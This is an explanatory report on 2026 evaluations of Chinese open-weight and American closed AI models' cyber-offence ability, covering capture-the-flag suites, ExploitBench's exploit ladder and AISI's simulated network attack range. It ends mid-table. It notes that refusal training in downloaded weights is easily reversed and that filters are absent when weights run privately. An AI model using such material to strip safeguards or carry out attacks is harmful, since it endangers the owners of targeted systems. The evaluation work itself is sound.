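# Chinese open-weight AI models and American frontier systems in 2026: cyber capabilities compared

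## Open weights, and how cyber ability is measured

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and every answer the model gives depends on them. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Others keep their models closed-weight, with the file on their own servers, and sell access through a website or a programming interface. In 2026, the leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies, while the strongest models overall were American and closed.

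A model that writes software well can usually also find and exploit flaws in software. In 2026, government institutes, laboratories and security firms estimated how far Chinese open-weight models trail American closed ones at this, mostly in months. These estimates depend heavily on the test used.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a fair account of the trade-offs of open weights. Among the benefits, a company can host an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and pay only for the computing. The developer cannot change or retire the model its users are running. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

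Developers lose some control over a model when they release its weights. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards run on the developer's servers and include filters that scan requests and replies, account monitoring, and bans for users who misbehave. Because system-level safeguards need a server that the developer controls, someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine has no filter unless they install one, and nobody else sees what they ask.

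A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can alter them, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes the same view. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes tests of how often the Chinese model refuses dangerous requests. It treats the results as a lower bound on misuse because the testers only tried prompting and did not alter the weights.

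Publication is also permanent. The developer of a closed model who learns of a new kind of misuse can tighten the filters the same day or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people can keep and share copies of the old one. A licence does little to prevent this misuse, because it would not restrain someone who already means to break the law. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carries the permissive MIT licence, with no regional limits according to the American chip maker NVIDIA, which lists the model in its catalogue. *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies Moonshot AI's model, refers to the company's own licence.

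Chinese developers also sell hosted access to their models, and they can run any filters they like on their own servers. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them itself rather than testing those services, and it warns that the hosted versions could behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards.

### The machines it takes

Running GLM-5.2 costs far more than downloading it because the model needs so much memory. It has about 743 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights alone fill almost 1,500 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run such models. *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes free software for serving language models, gives a practical minimum of 1,786 gigabytes in its configuration data. That much memory requires several servers linked together.

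Users can shrink the model by storing each number less precisely. At 8 bits, the weights take half the memory, and vLLM calls this version the practical default. It fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. A version that stores most of the weights at 4 bits takes about 465 gigabytes. CAISI tested the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not significantly reduced performance.

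GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small part of its network, about 39 billion parameters, to process each token (a word or a piece of one). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part, so the whole network has to stay loaded.

Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Its weights are stored at 4 bits per parameter, so they need roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have 1,440 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the text the model is working on. This is consistent with vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), which says the model needs at least sixteen B200s and barely fits on a single server of the newer B300s. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more such chips for serving many users.

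These models are not practical to run on a laptop, but the hardware they need can be rented. CAISI rented H200, B200 and B300 chips from cloud providers, and a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could presumably do the same. The hardware requirement keeps casual users from running a private copy, but it is a weak barrier to anyone with a budget.

### The developers and the models

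Three Chinese companies matter most here: DeepSeek, which released V4 Pro in April 2026; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, which makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer on a stock exchange. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, offers the weights on two public sites and names the tools for training them further, so the company expects and supports modification.

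The American models in these comparisons are OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, whose larger models are called Opus. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, explains that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and held back a general release because the model is skilled at attacking software.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Released |
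|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | closed | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | closed | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | closed | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | closed | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | closed, selected partners | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open | April 2026 |
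| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open | 16 July 2026, weights on 27 July |

As the last row shows, developers sometimes announce or host a model before publishing its weights, which complicates the dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service eleven days before it published the weights. According to SemiAnalysis's listing, the weights for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, were also still pending when Z.ai announced the model.

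### Seventy short tasks

The simplest way to test a model's cyber skill is to give it many small, separate problems, as UK AISI does with its narrow cyber tasks. These follow the format of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws.

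The full suite has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels:

| Level | Typical human solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens, and its score is the average success rate. AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

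The cap of 2.5 million tokens is low, and AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. AISI keeps it so that results from different years stay comparable, and because without it the best models solve too many tasks for the suite to distinguish between them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to a perfect score on the longest tasks. The suite can show with some confidence whether an open-weight model has caught up with the American models of February 2026. It is much worse at measuring how far that model is from those of April, because their scores are already close to the maximum. The cap seems to matter less for the comparison with the older models, since the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised it to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

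### ExploitBench

Security researchers distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw exists (often by crashing the program), from an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain control over the software or the machine. Many older benchmarks tested only whether a model could cause a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) aims to measure the remaining steps from a crash to control.

Their test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. Google has hardened V8 heavily, and the test leaves its defences on. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable version of the engine, its source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that later fixed it. The test therefore measures how much control over the engine the model can gain from a known flaw, not whether it can find one.

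Lee and Brumley divide that power into 16 capabilities on five levels. The lowest level has two capabilities, both for reaching the faulty code. The second has three for triggering the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the repaired one does not. The third has four for limited control over memory inside the sandbox, a walled-off area where V8 keeps a web page's objects, and the fourth has five for reaching memory outside it. The top level has two, control over what the program does next and, highest of all, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code in the target. Cheng and colleagues write that in a browser this is like taking over an entire tab, but the attacker does not yet control the whole computer.

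A model gets 300 turns per attempt, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than money or time because prices and speeds differ between providers for reasons unrelated to skill. They test each model three times on each flaw and credit it with every capability it reached in any attempt. Programs grade the attempts using secret values that change on every run, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or printing a value it saw earlier.

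There are two ways to report an ExploitBench result, and they can give quite different impressions. One is the number of flaws on which a model reached the top rung. The other, which CAISI uses, is the percentage of all available capabilities that the model captured. A hypothetical model that triggered all 41 flaws in every way the test recognises, but never got any further, would capture 5 of 16 capabilities on each flaw. It would score 31% without producing a single working exploit, so readers also need the top-rung count to interpret the percentage.

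CAISI's figures also come from its own version of the test, which reminds a model to carry on when it stops early. Lee and Brumley report results with and without such reminders, which helped GPT-5.5 on the middle rungs but badly hurt Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The benchmark and the flaws are also public, so later models may have been trained on text about them, a risk that will probably grow. AISI, by contrast, keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

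### The Last Ones

An attack on a company rarely consists of a single exploit. The attacker gets into a machine, looks around, steals a password, moves to the next machine and starts again. A cyber range tests this with a simulated network in which the model must carry an attack through many steps that depend on each other. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines on four subnetworks and a 32-step attack path that ends with taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the range's data, groups the steps into nine milestones.

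Models normally get ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, forty times the allowance for a narrow task. AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average and how often it completes them all.

Long attacks are harder than short tasks because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one failure ends the attempt. It will finish all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will finish in about 72%. Real models can retry, so this calculation underestimates their success, but it shows how a small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in how often a model completes a long attack. Endurance here means the ability to keep planning and acting correctly over that many steps.

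When a model gets stuck on a range, though, the cause is unclear. AISI points out that the model may lack the skill for one step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. AISI therefore treats its few ranges as weaker evidence about the gap than the narrow tasks.

The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, and there are no security staff or defensive tools, so a noisy action that would set off an alarm elsewhere has no consequences. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that the designers deliberately built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it is inside. The range does not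 show whether the model could beat a well-defended system.

### From many scores to one number

CAISI wanted a single scale on which to place every model, including models that had taken different tests. It borrowed one from psychometrics, where item response theory estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

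p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability θ equals difficulty δ, p is one half. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equals e^(θ − δ). A fixed gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI scales ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess Elo ratings.

Take a task that a model solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1. For a model 400 points higher the odds are 10 to 1, and it succeeds in 10 cases out of 11, or about 91%. In percentage points, the gain from the same 400 points depends on where the weaker model starts. A task that it solves 10% of the time rises to about 53%, but one that it already solves 90% of the time rises only to about 99%. (In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) describes the scale as 200 points for a factor of three.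 That is the same scale: the square root of ten is about 3.2.)

The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model is brilliant at short puzzles but hopeless at long attacks. The score therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. For general ability, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, including cyber. For cyber ability, it fitted a separate scale using ExploitBench, two older benchmarks, and a collection of hard capture-the-flag challenges. None of these is a cyber range, so a model's cyber score provides little evidence of how well it can sustain a long attack. Kimi K3's cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error.

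The American models' capability scores also come from tests without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 this way in its assessment of GLM-5.2, to find the most they could do, and UK AISI and CAISI did the same for the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place. An ordinary customer who wants help with an attack therefore gets less from an American model than its score suggests, while the score of a downloaded Chinese model is close to what its user can get.

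That score may even be a little low, because AISI says it made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability through tools, prompts and budgets. Testers call this work elicitation, and attackers with time to spare might do it.

### What a lag in months means

An open-weight model's lag is how long after the first closed model with about the same performance on the same test it was released. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag on those tasks is four months.

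A lag is therefore specific to one model and one test. The same model can be four months behind on short tasks and further behind on a cyber range. The lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Kimi K3 came out eleven days before its weights did, and Mythos Preview is dated from the day Anthropic announced it, although most people could not use it.

A four-month lag doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best capability in four months. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 1,000 points on CAISI's scale in January, and the best open-weight model scores 800. In April a new closed model scores 1,400, and in May a new open-weight model scores 1,000. The new open-weight model has a lag of four months because it matches the closed model of January, but that lag doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach 1,400.

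But the frontier, the highest capability of any model released so far, is now at 1,400. Open-weight models gained 200 points between January and May, or 50 a month. At that pace, they would gain the remaining 400 points in another eight months and reach 1,400 the following January, nine months after the closed model they match. If they instead gained 200 points a month, they would get there in July, three months after that model. The four-month lag measured in May is consistent with both outcomes, because it is the time they took to match a model released before the jump.

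In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models that date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen since it began testing. AISI says its result does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

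## DeepSeek V4 Pro: the gap in general ability

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and can take in a million tokens of text at once. On 1 May CAISI published an evaluation that put the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much smaller gap.

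### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row, which gives overall ability scores from CAISI's item response model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
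| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
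| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, and it succeeds about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds on the same task are about 3 to 1, and it succeeds about 76% of the time. The scores for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 each have a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true factor between the two models is probably between 11 and 18.

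Odds of 14 to 1 are consistent with a table in which the two models are often a few percentage points apart, because a test usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can. Suppose each of those groups makes up a third of a test, and DeepSeek solves half of the remaining third, for an overall score of 50%. If GPT-5.5 solves 93% of those remaining tasks, it scores about 64% overall, only 14 points higher.

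The eight-month figure is based on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance on this scale was most similar to that model's.

DeepSeek came much closer to GPT-5.5 on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, it scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen, it scored 46% against 79%.

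One explanation is that public questions, or text about them, end up in training data, and that developers tune their models to well-known tests. That probably accounts for some of the difference, but the held-out tests are also harder. GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on GPQA Diamond and on all three mathematics tests, which leaves almost no room for a gap. A large gap can also appear on a test that isn't held out. The widest in the table, 32% against 71%, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 hard challenges on a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University and doesn't count among its held-out tests.

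### Why DeepSeek's own report looks better

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 tests. V4 Pro beats all three on two measures of competitive programming and one set of hard mathematics problems, and it is close behind on many others. CAISI interprets these figures as a claim that V4 Pro is about as capable as American models that were then two months old.

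The comparison leaves out GPT-5.5, which was released only that month and scored 261 points above Opus 4.6 in CAISI's evaluation. It also leaves out the tests on which CAISI found the widest gaps. Most of the 22 tests are public, and on several of them every leading model already scores around 90%.

Test conditions also affect the scores, as the two benchmarks common to both reports show. The results on GPQA Diamond agree almost exactly, but those on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs faults in real software, differ. *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4 Pro 80.6% and Opus 4.6 80.8%, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. DeepSeek used its own agent framework, whereas CAISI gave every model the same standard agent and token budget. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' for reasons of this kind, but V4 Pro's score fell by almost seven points and Opus 4.6's by less than two.

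DeepSeek's model may work best with the tools its developer built for it, or CAISI's standard agent may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. The published figures aren't enough to tell. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result to rule out errors in its set-up, but that is a question-and-answer test, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent suited the model.

In the text of its report, DeepSeek makes more modest claims than its table suggests, estimating that the model trails the frontier in reasoning by three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CAISI estimates a gap of eight months, so the two disagree by much less than the headline scores suggest.

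All these results are for the preview version. DeepSeek updated the model in August, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 37.7% to 42.7%, according to the company's own figures listed by SemiAnalysis.

### Objections to the method

CAISI, an American government agency, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on tests that outsiders can't repeat. When the evaluation came out, CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, one of the benchmarks. A sceptic could suspect the agency of picking the tests on which DeepSeek looked worst. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results.

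That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't make PortBench any easier to check, and a suite fixed in advance can still favour one kind of ability. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test DeepSeek took, counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Weighting each test equally would presumably have narrowed the gap, because DeepSeek is nearly level in mathematics. Weighting the domains equally still seems more sensible, because every model scores at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, so they do little to show which model is better.

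CAISI tested DeepSeek on only some of the 285 cyber challenges and used the item response model to estimate its performance on the rest. This works if DeepSeek's strengths and weaknesses follow the usual pattern, but the cyber score would not reflect an unusual strength or weakness on the challenges DeepSeek never attempted.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits the cost of failed attempts.

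Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small, cheap model is fair on CAISI's own scale, because their scores, 800 and 749, are within the margin of error. The comparison will seem odd to anyone who accepts DeepSeek's claim to rival Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's price advantage is far greater against larger models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, put the cost per task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. The two American models are also more capable, so the figures show what a buyer saves by accepting a weaker model.

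### The same pattern in 2025

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they trailed American models on both cost and performance. The cost disadvantage had mostly gone by April 2026. CAISI had already seen the uneven pattern of abilities in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, and came within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. But on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. That was no better than DeepSeek V3.1, an older Chinese model, and worse than OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Because these tests were all public, the result is further evidence that the kind of task matters, however much contamination also affects the scores.

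### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, half CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months.

The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points take about seven months. Estimates of the gap range from four months to more than eight.

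Part of the reason is that frontier scores rise in steps. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5, the closest match, and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored at least as high. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the central scores of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5.

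The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This comparison covers a longer period than the one between open and closed models, and American open-weight models no longer help to narrow the gap. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

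### Artificial Analysis and the values at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis replaces these benchmarks as they become too easy for newer models, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points and Kimi K2.6 54. By June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 and Kimi K2.6 43 on version 4.1, whose new tests lowered both scores and reversed the models' order.

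| Date in 2026 | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 (tied) | 6 |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the June figure for Claude Fable 5. It also shows that a lag in months can be a poor measure of the distance to the best model. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but was nine points below the best closed model.

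In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the score. Open-weight models trailed by 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version. The 12-point figure understates the gap because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

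The jump from 3 to 12 may partly reflect the greater weight version 5 gives to long practical tasks, so it can't be treated as the amount by which public tests had inflated Chinese scores. Chinese models also don't do badly on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, 杨 gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%.

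The gap widened in November almost entirely because of Anthropic's new model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score had moved by one point since October.

The same Chinese model looks much closer when the gap is measured in time. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which keeps the same scale from year to year, and the engineer Sebastian Raschka uses it to calculate how far models lag. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his values for 3 December as 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that Kimi had matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model's release. The lags he calculated for other open-weight models are mostly between two and six months.

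The 64 days end when Moonshot published the weights in early November, so they don't account for Fable 5.2. They also depend on which model happened to reach 337 first. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, and that this could favour closed models, and so overstate the lag, if testers run more of them.

Forecasts of the gap have been inaccurate. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit until the lag reached zero on 3 December, but warned that a single benchmark might not give the whole picture. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind on the Progress Index. Tom's Hardware now suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts access to chips and American developers make it harder to train on their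 models' answers. This forecast depends on how well both measures work.

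## GLM-5.2: narrow skills against long attacks

Estimates of general ability don't show how far behind the Chinese models are at attacking software, because a model can be better or worse at that than at other tasks. AISI published its first measurement of the gap in cyber capabilities in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight cyber model when it was released, and found them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 was the stronger of the two.

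| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | as far as Opus 4.5, under seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, five months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

### Short tasks

GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty in AISI's 70 narrow tasks. The results by level matter because a model could reach the same average by solving every easy task and hardly any hard ones. The evidence for the hardest level is thin, though, because it has only eight tasks with five attempts each. Solving one more task on every attempt would raise a model's score on that level by 12.5 percentage points.

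The gap was wider in 2025. In similar internal tests by AISI, open-weight models released between January and September of that year trailed by six to ten months. The Chinese developers therefore seem to have gained ground even while the closed models were improving quickly. But the new estimate comes from two models, and its range overlaps with the old one, so the two estimates are not enough to establish a trend.

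### Where the long attack stopped

In AISI's ten runs of The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled about a third of the way through the attack.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's chart, on which two newer American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the attack. GLM-5.2 was less than seven months behind the model it matched, but the best closed models had completed most of the 21 steps it never reached.

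DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than AISI's headline implies. It performed below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released seven months earlier and which AISI does not consider part of the cyber frontier even when it was released. Better closed models already existed at that point, so DeepSeek's lag on this range must be more than seven months. The upper end of "four to seven months" applies only to GLM-5.2.

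AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. Ten runs per model don't fully make up for that, since they all take place on the same network. If a model can't get past one obstacle in that network, all ten runs will probably end there.

Failing one narrow task doesn't prevent a model from trying the other 69, but a model that stalls at step 11 of the range gets no credit for later steps, many of which it might have been able to do. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly consistent with this one, so a single odd step is less likely to explain GLM-5.2's performance.

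Ten runs are also too few to detect rare successes, which matter because an attacker may need only one. A model with a 10% chance of completing the attack in each run would still fail all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

### Skill or endurance

AISI's chart doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled for lack of skill or lack of endurance, but the shape of its curve offers a small clue. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 stayed together for 11 steps, and they would probably have separated earlier if GLM-5.2 were simply less reliable at every step. GLM-5.2 may have reached a step it couldn't do, or it may work well until the record of its work becomes too long to manage.

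A run of 100 million tokens is a hundred times what DeepSeek V4 Pro can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the usual remedy in runs on this range, context compaction, which replaces older parts of the run's record with something shorter. If a model finds a password at step 5 and the shortened record omits it, the model could fail at step 12 despite having all the skill that step requires.

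Testers could separate the two explanations by starting a fresh run at the step where the model stalled and giving it everything it had found up to then. If the model passed the step easily, the problem was probably endurance, whereas another failure would probably mean it lacked the skill.

The best available evidence on this point comes from a security firm that ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) covers three sets of tests:

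- Atomic Tasks, which are technical problems with a clear limit. GLM-5.2 did best here. It solved three that required it to exploit a flaw in several stages and to change course when its first approach failed.
- CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks with many stages. GLM-5.2 solved none of them. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit and then failed to carry that progress through the remaining steps.
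- FrontierCyber, which is open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 again solved nothing, although it inspected source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour in ways that were relevant to real research.

Irregular places GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. All three closed models did better on CyScenarioBench. The firm concludes that GLM-5.2's techniques are about as sophisticated as those of the closed models and that its main weakness is sustained execution.

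This supports the endurance explanation, since the same model showed technical depth on short problems but failed on long ones. It isn't conclusive, because a long scenario can require a technique that none of the short problems tested. Irregular's summary also gives no overall score for the short problems, so it's hard to tell how representative the three solved tasks are.

These tests also measure what a model can do alone. A skilled person watching the run could perform the missing step or remind the model of what it had forgotten. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is therefore better evidence about fully automated attacks than about what an experienced attacker could do with its help.

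### Near Opus 4.6 and far from Mythos Preview

CAISI (2026) finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It therefore lagged by about six months in general ability and four months in cyber ability.

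CAISI's cyber result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, even though the two agencies used different tests. But none of CAISI's cyber tests is a long attack either. For the capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI set a budget of one million weighted tokens. Tokens the model writes count fully toward that budget, while most of the tokens it reads count at a small fraction.

The scores below are from the same assessment, in percent.

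| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
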